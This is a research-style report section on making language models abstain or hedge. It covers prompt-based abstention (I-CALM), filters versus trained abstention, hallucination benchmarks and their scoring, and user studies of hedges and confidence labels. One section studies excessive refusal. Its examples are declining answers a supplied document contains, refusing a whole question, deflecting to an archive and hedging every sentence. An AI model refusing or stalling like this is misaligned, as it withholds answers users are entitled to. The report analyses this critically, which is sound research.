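Many developers cannot train or inspect the models they use. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to improve abstention by changing only the prompt. They asked the model for a confidence score and told it how many points each outcome would earn, such as +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and +0.4 for declining. The prompt also included principles such as "Do not make assumptions without evidence." When the model declined, they used a second prompt to make it guess and see whether declining had avoided an error.

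On PopQA, this lowered GPT-5 mini's coverage from 97% to 56% and its selective risk from 53% to 36%. The model withheld 64% of its wrong answers and kept 81% of its correct ones. A simpler instruction to say "I don't know" when uncertain was unreliable, cutting coverage to 29% for GPT-5 mini and to 0.2% for Llama 3 8B.

I-CALM had a lower risk than an ordinary filter on two of three models. The filter ranked each model's answers by stated confidence and released as many as I-CALM did. On GPT-5 mini, the filter's risk was 32%, lower than I-CALM's 36%. I-CALM did slightly better on a small Gemini model (32.2% against 33.0%) and clearly better on Llama (52% against 57%). Zong and colleagues report that I-CALM improved abstention quality by 28.7% over the filter. That figure averages an 8% loss on GPT-5 mini, a 16% gain on Gemini and a 78% gain on Llama, so it mostly reflects the gain on Llama,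 the weakest model.

The models responded to the announced payoffs but didn't follow them closely. A reward of 0.4 for declining means a model should answer only when it is at least 70% likely to be right, yet GPT-5 mini was right on 64% of the questions it answered. It earned about 0.34 points per question, less than the 0.4 it would have earned by always declining. The other two models also earned less than they would have by always declining. In a version without the principles, raising the penalty for errors from 1 to 100 should have made GPT-5 mini stop answering almost entirely, but its risk stayed at about 42%. Raising the reward for declining to 40 lowered the risk to 29%.

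### Control, transfer and cost

A filter gives a developer much more control over coverage than training a model to abstain. The same model can use a low cut-off for casual chat and a high one in a hospital, while a model trained to abstain has one answer rate. Adding a filter to such a model can only make it decline more, because the model produces no draft answer to release for the questions it already declines. Zhang and colleagues tried this with TruthRL on Qwen3 8B. On two of the three datasets, the combination sometimes did better than TAPS at low coverage, but it did worse near TruthRL's own coverage.

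The evidence on transfer doesn't clearly favour either design. TruthRL's trained behaviour carried over reasonably well to new datasets, apart from MuSiQue, while Terven and colleagues' selector failed on NQ-Open. Zhang and colleagues trained a separate model for each dataset, so their comparison doesn't test transfer. RLCR did better than separate classifiers on new datasets, which is some evidence for training the answering model to estimate its own confidence. Filters are easier to repair, though. If a filter still ranks answers well on a new kind of question, a developer can recalibrate it on a few hundred labelled answers without retraining the answering model.

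Filters can also take much less time to train. In Terven and colleagues' study, preparing drafts and labels for all three selectors took under two hours, and each selector then took about 40 minutes to train. Each reinforcement learning run took about two hours on a quarter as many questions. TAPS doesn't save this time, since its accuracy training takes about as long as TruthRL, but many developers already train for accuracy. When the system is in use, a probe adds almost no computation, whereas semantic entropy required ten extra answers per question. A filter also needs a full draft of every answer, including those users never see.

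For short factual questions, these results make a model trained for accuracy, with a filter on its answers, the better starting point. A method that trains models to abstain should have to beat that baseline at the same coverage. Most of the evidence comes from open models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. Larger models may have better confidence signals, or may learn to abstain while their answer rate stays controllable. In longer answers, the system would have to decide whether to abstain on each claim, which none of these experiments tested.

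Training is still useful because it can teach a model to ask for clarification when a question is ambiguous, whereas a filter can only withhold a draft.

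## Excessive refusal and how it is measured together with guessing

Training and filtering reduce wrong answers partly by making a system decline more questions, and some of the answers it then withholds would have been right. Suppose a user supplies the newspaper report on Harrow Mill and the mill's register, and asks when the mill closed and why. The newspaper gives the date, but neither document explains the closure. A system can refuse too much in several ways:

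- It replies "I don't know", although the newspaper prints the date.
- It declines the whole question because it can't establish the cause.
- It tells the user to try a local archive, without giving the date first.
- It hedges every sentence ("the mill may possibly have closed around 13 March 1931"), so the user can't tell that the date has good support and the cause has none.

The hedged reply is the hardest to count because it contains the right date, so many tests would mark it correct. Referring the user elsewhere is appropriate when the system has no answer, or when somebody needs to check a drug dose, but the system should first state whatever it can support.

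Some of these refusals come from training. A penalty for errors can make a model almost stop answering, and training it to be careful about harm may also make it too cautious on factual questions. Other refusals come from the prompt, for example from a bare instruction to say "I don't know" when uncertain.

Systems that decline a whole question often do so because they make one decision per reply. The chance of at least one error grows with the number of claims, so a filter that judges a long reply as a whole may withhold it even if each claim would pass alone.

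### Counting the right answers that refusals lose

A researcher can test whether a model refuses too often by making it answer the questions it declined. Kalai and colleagues did this with GPT-5-mini in a rerun of SimpleQA, and their results allow a rough estimate. By declining, the model lost 27% of the right answers it could have given, though some of those may have been lucky guesses. But about nine in ten of its refusals avoided an error. Either figure alone gives a misleading impression of how cautious the model was.

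Those refusals were reasonable as a group, but the same caution could be excessive on everyday questions. If the withheld answers were right 80% of the time, giving them would raise the expected score at any penalty below 4 for a wrong answer.

A refusal is easier to fault when the system has a document containing the answer. When Joren and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet passages sufficient to answer the questions, seven of its nine failures were refusals, which a count of wrong answers alone would have missed.

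### Giving a smaller answer

The best reply to the question about Harrow Mill gives the date, names the newspaper and adds that neither document explains the closure. To produce this reply, the system has to decide for each claim whether to state it. The filters described earlier can delete single claims, but without good confidence scores they also delete most of the correct ones.

When only the exact details are uncertain, a system can give a less precise answer. Suppose it has no documents and recalls the closing date only vaguely. "In 1931" is true whenever "13 March 1931" is, so it is at least as probable, and "in the 1930s" is safer still. The probabilities and values in the table are invented, and an error loses 3 points.

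| Answer | Chance of being true | Points if true | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 March 1931 | 0.35 | 1.0 | −1.60 |
| In 1931 | 0.65 | 0.6 | −0.66 |
| In the 1930s | 0.95 | 0.3 | 0.14 |
| "I don't know" | – | – | 0 |

A system that considered only the exact date would decline, but giving the decade is slightly better. Declining would be better if a true answer of "in the 1930s" were worth less than about 0.16 points. A vaguer answer, such as "in the last thousand years", is almost certainly true but worth nothing.

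Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap*, proposed GRANOLA QA, which scores answers separately for accuracy and informativeness. Each question has a list of correct answers from specific to general, such as a date of birth and then the year. An answer is accurate if it matches any of them, and it scores higher for informativeness if the match is more specific. They also tested a method that samples several answers and combines them into one as specific as the samples allow. For example, samples that name different days in 1931 would become "1931". Compared with ordinary answering, this raised accuracy by nearly 20 percentage points on average, and by more for rare entities. Vaguer answers are easier to get right, so that gain means little without the informativeness score.

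If the question itself lacks a detail, the system can ask for it, but asking takes up the user's time and often isn't necessary. For the question about *Casino Royale*, a model can give the year of each film. When there are too many possibilities to list, as with the dog's dose of prednisone, it has to ask.

When a search finds nothing, an answer that names the source searched gives the user a supported fact instead of only a refusal. For example, "I didn't find John Hale in the January 1931 register" lets the user try another year. The software should take the source details from its search log, because a model can also report a search that never happened.

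### How single scores mislead

Suppose two models each answer 100 questions. The table adds a third system that declines everything.

| | Model A | Model B | Declines everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 80 | 30 | 0 |
| Wrong | 15 | 10 | 0 |
| Declined | 5 | 60 | 100 |
| Coverage | 95% | 40% | 0% |
| Selective risk | 16% | 25% | – |
| Hallucination rate | 75% | 14% | 0% |
| Net score | 65 | 20 | 0 |

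The last two rows use formulas from Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, a test of factual knowledge from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. If *c* answers are correct, *p* partly correct, *i* incorrect and *a* withheld, then

hallucination rate = *i* / (*p* + *i* + *a*),

net score = 100 × (*c* − *i*) / (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*).

An answer from model B is more likely to be false, even though B's hallucination rate is far lower. The formula leaves out correct answers, so it measures how a model behaves when it fails to answer correctly, but not how often it fails. If B learned the answers to 40 of the questions it declines, its rate would rise from 14% to 33% without any new errors. A model can never lower this rate by answering a question it would otherwise have declined, even if the answer is correct.

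Model B also scores below model A when the penalty for errors is higher, unless an error loses more than 10 points. With a penalty that large, both models score far below a system that never answers.

The net score sets the penalty for a wrong answer at 1, so it rewards answering when the chance of being right is above 50%. Because it combines right and wrong answers into one number, very different models can get almost the same score. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reports a net score of 42 for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 43 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Argon was right on 50% of the questions and Astra on 63%, but their hallucination rates of 15% and 51% imply that Argon was wrong on about 8% of all questions and Astra on about 19%. The better choice between them probably depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do.

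SimpleQA Verified combines the numbers differently. Haas, Yona and colleagues at Google made this 1,000-question version of SimpleQA in 2025 by removing wrong reference answers and near-duplicates and balancing the topics. Its main score, F1, is the harmonic mean of accuracy over all questions and accuracy over the questions attempted. With *N* questions, of which a model attempts *m* and gets *c* right, this simplifies to

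F1 = 2*c* / (*N* + *m*).

Model A scores 0.82 and model B 0.43. One more answer with probability *p* of being right adds an average of 2*p* to the numerator and 1 to the denominator, so it raises the score on average if *p* is greater than half the current F1. Guessing therefore helps model A when its chance of being right is above 41%, and model B when its chance is above 21%. This threshold is never higher than 50%, and it is lowest for the lowest-scoring models. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest score at the launch, 55.6 out of 100, so even for that model a guess with more than a 28% chance of being right would raise the score on average.

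### What AA-Omniscience asks

The original AA-Omniscience had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. A program based on language models wrote them from authoritative sources and removed the easy and ambiguous ones. Models answer without search or other tools. The instructions tell them that abstaining is better than being wrong and that they should answer only if confident. Models may therefore guess more often in ordinary use. The questions are deliberately hard, so the rates don't apply to everyday questions.

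Another language model grades the replies. For a question about the heating value of coal coke, with the reference answer 24.8, it should grade "25" as partly correct. Such an answer neither raises nor lowers the net score, and it affects the hallucination rate in the same way as a refusal. The benchmark therefore scores a less precise answer no better or worse than "I don't know". It is doubtful whether "in the 1930s" would count as partly correct when the question asks for an exact date, since the grading rules require a nearly complete answer.

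In Jackson and colleagues' first results, from 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero, and a system that declined every question would have come fourth. Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest net score, 4.8. GPT-5 at high effort answered more questions correctly (39% against 36%) but had a hallucination rate of 81%.

In October 2026 the company replaced the test with version 1.1. It removed questions that had become too easy or were public, added new ones and corrected faulty ones; these changes lowered net scores by an average of 2 points (Artificial Analysis, 2026). According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the test has 3,000 private questions, each asked once.

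### What current models score

The table shows results on version 1.1 with each model's effort setting, which controls how much it reasons before it answers.

| Model (effort) | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong, out of all questions | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | 79% | about 57% | about 12% | 67 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (xhigh) | 78% | about 59% | about 13% | 65 |
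| Claude Fable 5.2 (high) | 77% | about 57% | about 13% | 64 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (max) | between 65% and 79% | 59% | between 12% and 21% | – |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | about 65% | 50% | about 17% | 48 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 58% | 11% | about 5% | 54 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 48% | 4% | about 2% | 46 |

The accuracy and net scores for Fable come from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. Subtracting the net score from accuracy gives the share of wrong answers, which is used to calculate the hallucination rate. Because the published scores are whole numbers, that rate could be off by about 6 points. The results for Opus and the two Gemini models come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), except the accuracy for Opus, which is calculated from its other two scores.

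Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives the rate for GPT-6.2 Astra and a rate of 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. It ranks Astra second in accuracy, behind Fable 5.2 and ahead of Opus.

No model leads on both accuracy and restraint. Fable 5.2 answers the most questions correctly, but on the rest it gives a wrong answer more often than it abstains. Carbon comes closest to combining accuracy with restraint, answering more than half of the questions correctly and about one in twenty incorrectly. Fable scores highest if an error loses less than about 3 points and Argon if it loses more than about 4, with Carbon slightly ahead in between. The figures are too coarsely rounded to give exact thresholds.

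The comparison also takes each model's behaviour as given, but a filter on Fable's answers could in principle match Carbon. Per hundred questions, it would have to remove about 7 of Fable's 12 wrong answers and no more than 21 of its 79 right ones. If the confidence scores of right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, the filter would need an AUROC of about 0.74. Many of the signals described earlier reached that level on easier questions, but it is unknown whether any would do so on Fable's answers to these questions.

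Reasoning effort makes little difference to Fable's hallucination rate at the three settings listed, but Carbon's rate rises from 4% at medium effort to 11% at high effort. More reasoning didn't necessarily make Carbon worse, because it may also have produced more right answers. The small model LFM3-1.7B has a rate of 8%, lower than Carbon's at high effort. On the older version of the test, Artificial Analysis listed an even smaller model, MiniCPM5-1B, at 1%. A model of that size can't know many of the answers, so it must have declined to answer nearly every question.

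The hallucination rate also does not reflect much of the past year's progress. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) reported a rate of 48% for Claude 4.1 Opus, then the leader. Fable has a higher rate, but it answered only about 12% of all questions wrongly, compared with about 31% for Claude 4.1 Opus. Its rate is higher because it answers so many more questions correctly that the questions it does not answer correctly are few and probably harder. The comparison is inexact because the questions changed, but that is unlikely to explain such a large drop in wrong answers.

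Models can also guess less without losing right answers. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the rate on the older version fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, both at maximum effort, with no loss of accuracy. Argon's rate fell from 15% on the older version to 4% on the new one, but this drop is harder to interpret. The questions changed, but GPT-6 Astra's rate hardly moved (51% and 50%), so Argon itself may have changed too.

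Artificial Analysis also includes these results in its Intelligence Index, where accuracy counts for 10% and one minus the hallucination rate counts for 5%. Fable at maximum effort and Carbon at high effort each get about 10 of those 15 points, even though Fable's net score is 13 points higher. A model that declined every question would get 5 of the 15 points.

Safety refusals further complicate the scores. The company labels its Fable 5.2 results "Default Fallback". *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that, for the earlier Fable 5, another model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered in its place on roughly 8% of the Intelligence Index tasks, mostly science questions, and that the published scores blended the two. The Fable 5.2 scores may therefore also combine models. Without a fallback, a safety refusal would presumably count as "not attempted" and lower the hallucination rate, even though it doesn't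 show whether the model could have answered correctly.

### Longer answers on public questions

*Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, a 2026 report by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, covers failures that tests of short answers miss. Full Fact's staff asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. They then assessed the replies to 22 questions by hand, on subjects ranging from simple facts to voter ID and support for asylum seekers. The five criteria were factuality, timeliness, consistency, civic responsibility and transparency. Transparency includes whether a chatbot communicates uncertainty, cites good sources and separates fact from opinion.

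Many of the answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the core misinformation about the more sensitive questions. But some presented outdated information as current, and several gave rules for one part of the UK as if they applied throughout the UK. Refusing would have been a poor remedy for either problem. A chatbot can give the date of its information, and it can ask where the user lives or add a few words to say which nation a rule applies to.

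Full Fact also found a handful of clear inconsistencies, including one model that abandoned a coherent answer altogether. Twenty-two questions are too few to estimate how often chatbots fail in general, but asking them daily shows how a model's answers to particular questions can change from day to day even when its average score stays the same. A single run of 3,000 questions can't show this, and somebody who asks only once can't tell that the next day's answer might be different.

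## How readers understand labels and hedges

In March 1951 a US intelligence estimate called an attack on Yugoslavia that year "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, a senior CIA analyst who had helped write it, meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. A State Department official had taken the phrase to mean much less, so Kent asked the colleagues who had agreed on the wording what they had meant. Their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. In *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) he proposed fixed meanings for such words, such as 75%, give or take about 12 points, for "probable".

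The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate research for governments, uses a scale of this kind. "Likely" means 66–100% and "very likely" means 90–100%. The IPCC separately rates its confidence in a finding, from very low to very high, based on the quality of the evidence and how consistent it is. "Likely" has a narrower range in other scales, 55–80% in ICD 203 and 55–70% in the table that Eikema and colleagues used to train models. Of these three scales, a claim with an 85% chance of being true is "likely" only on the IPCC scale.

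Readers who see only a verbal probability, such as "very likely", tend to interpret it as closer to 50% than the writer intended. Budescu, Por and colleagues (2014) found this pattern when they tested sentences from IPCC reports in 24 countries and 17 languages. Printing the numerical range beside the words brought readers closer to the intended meaning. Such misreadings can change decisions. If "very likely" stands for 90% in a model's answers, a reader who takes it to mean 70% and needs at least 75% will reject an answer that was good enough to use.

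### How much readers differ

Language models hedge with a wider variety of phrases than any official scale includes. For *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) had four models write hedged answers and collected five ratings from 0 to 100 for each of 10,000 answers. An earlier survey that other researchers had relied on covered only 18 phrases.

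Tao and colleagues kept only about a quarter of their 50,000 ratings. They first identified the workers who always gave 0 to outright refusals, as the instructions required. For each level of confidence, they then dropped every rating more than one standard deviation from those workers' average. If everybody's ratings had followed the same bell curve, this filter would have kept about two-thirds of them. Some of the discarded ratings were careless, such as a score of 100 for "I can't answer", but others may have been honest disagreement. The final set has 1,622 expressions, each with at least three remaining ratings. A small model trained on other ratings predicted the expressions' average ratings with a typical error of 7 points, compared with 14 for GPT-5. The small model is useful to a developer choosing words for a given probability, but the test covers only phrases on which the remaining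 raters agreed.

Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, preserved more of the disagreement by asking readers for ranges. Native speakers of seven languages read 80 hedged answers per language and gave the lowest and highest confidence the model seemed to have in each. The average range was 22 points wide in Italian, 23 in English and 29 in Hindi. One reader's interpretation of a hedge therefore covers about a quarter of the scale, not counting differences between readers.

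Italian and Hindi speakers gave higher numbers than the others to the weakest hedges, and Japanese speakers gave lower numbers to the strongest. These differences may come from culture or from the hedges themselves. GPT-5 mini wrote the hedges in each language, and native speakers didn't check all of them beforehand, so a "weak" hedge in Italian may have been stronger than one in German. Each language also had only seven to ten raters.

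The same study compared the confidence readers perceive with the confidence computed from 23 versions of open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. On multiple-choice questions, token probabilities were the best calibrated, followed by agreement across ten samples, hedges, and stated percentages. Some stated percentages were below 25% for the model's own choice among four options, which is lower than the chance of guessing correctly. When the models answered in their own words, the calibration error was large for both hedges (0.49) and token probabilities (0.54), though slightly lower for hedges. Calibration was also generally better in English than in the other languages, so somebody who asks in Japanese may get a less reliable hedge and also interpret it differently.

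### What hedges do to people's decisions

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, tested whether hedges help people reach the right answer. They gave 404 people in the US eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Three of the four groups saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was right on half of the questions. For two of these groups, the researchers added a hedge to half of the answers at random, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but...") or impersonally ("It's not clear, but..."). All participants could also search the internet.

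| Group | Final answers that were right | Final answers that matched the AI's |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 74.2% | 58.4% |
| AI without hedges | 63.9% | 80.9% |
| AI with first-person hedges | 72.8% | 74.8% |
| AI with impersonal hedges | 67.9% | 77.6% |

First-person hedges raised accuracy by about 9 percentage points. Impersonal hedges raised it by 4 points, which could be chance. The difference between the two kinds of hedge could also be chance, so the experiment doesn't establish that first-person hedges such as "I'm not sure" work better. Within each group, the impersonal hedge lowered agreement more for the answers that carried it (from 84.7% to 70.9%) than the first-person hedge did (from 79.5% to 73.4%). First-person hedges also made people less willing to use the system.

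Kim and colleagues placed hedges at random, so a hedge didn't indicate whether an answer was wrong. The hedges helped by making people more cautious about a system that was wrong half the time. In the first-person group, a hedge raised people's accuracy from 43.6% to 52.0% when the AI was wrong and lowered it from 92.2% to 89.2% when the AI was right. If the system were right 95% of the time, the same shifts would lower overall accuracy by about 2 points. Hedges that matched the model's actual chance of being right should work better.

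*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) came closer to testing such hedges. The 301 participants each read 40 answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or a GPT-4o model and estimated the chance that each was right. When they saw the models' ordinary explanations, their estimates had an AUROC of 0.59 to 0.60, barely better than chance. The models' token-based confidence reached 0.75 to 0.78 on the same questions. Steyvers and colleagues call this difference the discrimination gap. They also found a calibration gap, with people mostly overestimating how often the models were right. Longer explanations made people more confident without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones.

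In a second experiment, the answers began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", regardless of the model's real confidence. When Steyvers and colleagues kept only the cases where the wording matched that confidence, both gaps narrowed. This result is a simulation, since no participant used a system whose hedges were consistently reliable. Better estimates didn't lead to better decisions on the multiple-choice questions. People chose the model's option 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's option was right in 39% of those cases. They could see that an answer was doubtful but didn't know a better one. A reader who can search or ask an expert might benefit more.

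Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave people those options in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* and still found no gain in accuracy. They used a design close to that of Kim and colleagues, with 192 participants and eight medical questions, but showed uncertainty as numbers and graphics instead of hedges. Accuracy was 65.7% with no uncertainty information, 61.7% with a score for the whole answer, 64.6% with a score for each reasoning step, and 64.8% with doubtful words shaded red. These differences could be due to chance, but they don't suggest an improvement. Shading doubtful words raised agreement with the AI from 67.4% to 73.0%.

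Villavicencio and colleagues didn't test first-person hedges, so this result doesn't refute the earlier one. The scores may also have been poor, since the researchers didn't select them for quality and models are often overconfident. Still, the study shows that adding uncertainty information to an answer isn't enough to make people use it well. Microsoft's *Linguistic uncertainty expressions*, a design guide based on Kim and colleagues' work, recommends first-person hedges but warns that measures against overreliance can backfire.

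### Whether readers ignore labels

Readers notice labels, but often not enough to change what they do. In the largest of these experiments, reported in *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed 5,151 US adults a screenshot of one chatbot answer about a houseplant, a physics problem or a drug dose. On a five-point scale, people rated the accuracy of answers labelled high-confidence at 3.77 and those labelled low-confidence at 3.62. They rated right answers at 3.77 and wrong ones, such as advice to water a snake plant every day, at 3.62. The labels were unrelated to whether the answers were right, yet they affected ratings as much as correctness did, though both effects were small.

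When Warren and colleagues then revealed whether the answer was right, trust fell by 1.4 points for wrong answers and rose by 0.5 for right ones. These changes were far larger than the effect of any label. Trust fell most when a wrong answer had carried a high-confidence label, though this may be partly because trust started higher.

Kim and colleagues found a similar pattern in people's decisions. People still accepted 48% of the wrong answers that carried a first-person hedge, compared with 56% of the unhedged ones in the same group. These results allow a rough check on the earlier payoffs, which assumed that a hedge reduces the harm of an error by 73% and the value of a right answer by 40%. Here, hedging reduced acceptance of wrong answers by 15% and of right answers by 3%. If harm and value fall in proportion to acceptance, a hedged answer is the best choice when its chance of being right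 is between about 73% and 93%, instead of between 57% and 85%. Hedging would then mostly replace plain answers, and the system should still abstain on an answer that is 60% likely to be right. These numbers come from an exploratory analysis of 92 people, so they shouldn't replace the assumed payoffs, but they are a reason to measure the actual ones.

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) found in *Relying on the Unreliable* that people rely heavily on a model's answers whether or not the wording marks them as certain. If a system hedges only some of its claims, readers will probably treat the rest as established.

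### Whether a "supported" tag stops people checking

A "supported" tag could do harm if readers take it as a reason not to open the source. One of the eight people Warren and colleagues interviewed read "high confidence" this way: "you double-checked, you verified. So I wouldn't need to do that". Others took 85% confidence to mean the chance that the answer was right, the share of it that was accurate, or how closely it followed its source. Several changed their interpretation during the interview.

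Behaviour in Villavicencio and colleagues' experiment is consistent with this. People who saw a score for each reasoning step opened links on 32% of questions and searched the web on 25%, compared with 56% and 34% in the group with no scores. The size of the drop in link use is uncertain because a separate breakdown for the same group gives 12% when the AI was right and 20% when it was wrong, which is hard to reconcile with 32% overall. The scores also may not be the cause, because they appeared in a diagram of arguments for and against the answer, which gave people more to read. One participant skipped checking because the tool seemed to "summarize all key information".

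People don't check sources much even without such tags. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026), users hovered over or clicked references less than 25% of the time on every chatbot tested, yet mostly rated their satisfaction above 4. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, people clicked a link for about a third of the answers but reported relying on the linked sources for about two-thirds. One participant explained that seeing a link title that matched the AI's answer was enough.

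A citation can reassure people who never open it. *Search Arena* (2025) analysed which of two chatbot answers people preferred. Citations that supported a claim raised preference by 0.29 on the study's statistical scale, and irrelevant ones raised it by 0.27. Users evidently gave little weight to whether a citation supported the claim, though preferring an answer isn't the same as believing it. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) reports that trust usually falls when people check a reference and find it inaccurate, but this helps only those who check.

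Nobody in these studies saw a "supported" tag, so the evidence is indirect. The risk of trusting tags also depends on how many errors they catch. The automatic judges in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* caught between two-thirds and three-quarters of unsupported claims. A reader who trusted their tags completely would miss more errors than before only if the reader had been catching a larger share alone, which is unlikely for somebody who opens one link in four. A lawyer or doctor who normally checks every source is more likely to miss errors by trusting the tags instead. For such readers, the tag should show what the system checked, for example "matches a sentence in the newspaper report", and quote the sentence.

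### Ways to show the four classes

Suppose a system has correctly sorted its claims about Harrow Mill and has to show the reader the result. It could do this through the wording of each sentence, or with numbers, tags, links or separate paragraphs.

| Display | Example | What it can show | Tests with users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | "The register lists nobody in April, so the mill had no workers by then" | all four classes, if the wording is precise | hedges tested by Kim, Steyvers and their colleagues; wording for the classes untested |
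| Numbers | "90%" | probability, not class | tested by Villavicencio, Warren and their colleagues, with no clear benefit |
| Tag on each claim | "hypothesis" | all four classes | related highlighting tested, but not these tags |
| Link to evidence | a link to the newspaper report | where to check a supported fact or a conclusion's premises | tested; useful mainly to people who open it |
| Separate paragraphs | "What the records state", then "Possible explanations" | all four classes | not tested in these studies |

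The best evidence supports using wording, but only to express doubt. No experiment tested whether readers can tell a hypothesis from a hedged answer when both use "may". Naming rival explanations, as in the rewritten Harrow Mill answer, should make the difference clearer.

Most of Warren and colleagues' interviewees preferred percentages to labels such as "high confidence" because percentages seemed more exact. In the experiment, though, percentages produced lower initial trust than labels. Lower trust is appropriate when an answer is wrong, but none of the four confidence displays tested made people noticeably better at telling right answers from wrong ones. A single number also can't show which part of a long answer is doubtful, and *U-Lens* (2026) treats finding that part as one of the things readers need help with.

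Marking individual claims solves that problem but can make people too suspicious. Warren and colleagues cite one study in which colouring text by its factuality made answers easier to check. In another study they cite, highlighting uncertain passages reduced overreliance but led people to reject more correct answers. If tags named the four classes, readers would also have to learn what "conclusion" and "hypothesis" mean here. The interviews suggest that even "confidence" needs explaining.

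Links to sources have mixed effects on readers' trust and reliance. *PaperTrail* (2026) reviews earlier experiments and reports that verifiable sources reduced reliance on wrong answers and supported reliance on right ones, whereas explanations increased reliance on both. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) adds that citations can increase trust even when the support is weak. The link's design may matter as much as its presence. Warren and colleagues' interviewees wanted the exact passage to open within the chat, next to the claim, so that checking took less effort. For a conclusion, the chat would need to show a passage for each premise.

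Putting different kinds of claims in separate paragraphs requires no special symbols. Paragraph breaks, like wording, survive copying into an email, while coloured tags may not. But this layout can split up claims that belong together. A reader who wants to know why the mill closed would find the date in one paragraph and the possible causes in another, and might copy only one of them.

An experiment could compare all five displays on the same answers, with errors about as common as in real use. It should measure which sources readers open, whether they can tell which claims a source states, and whether their final decisions improve, because trust ratings alone don't measure any of these.
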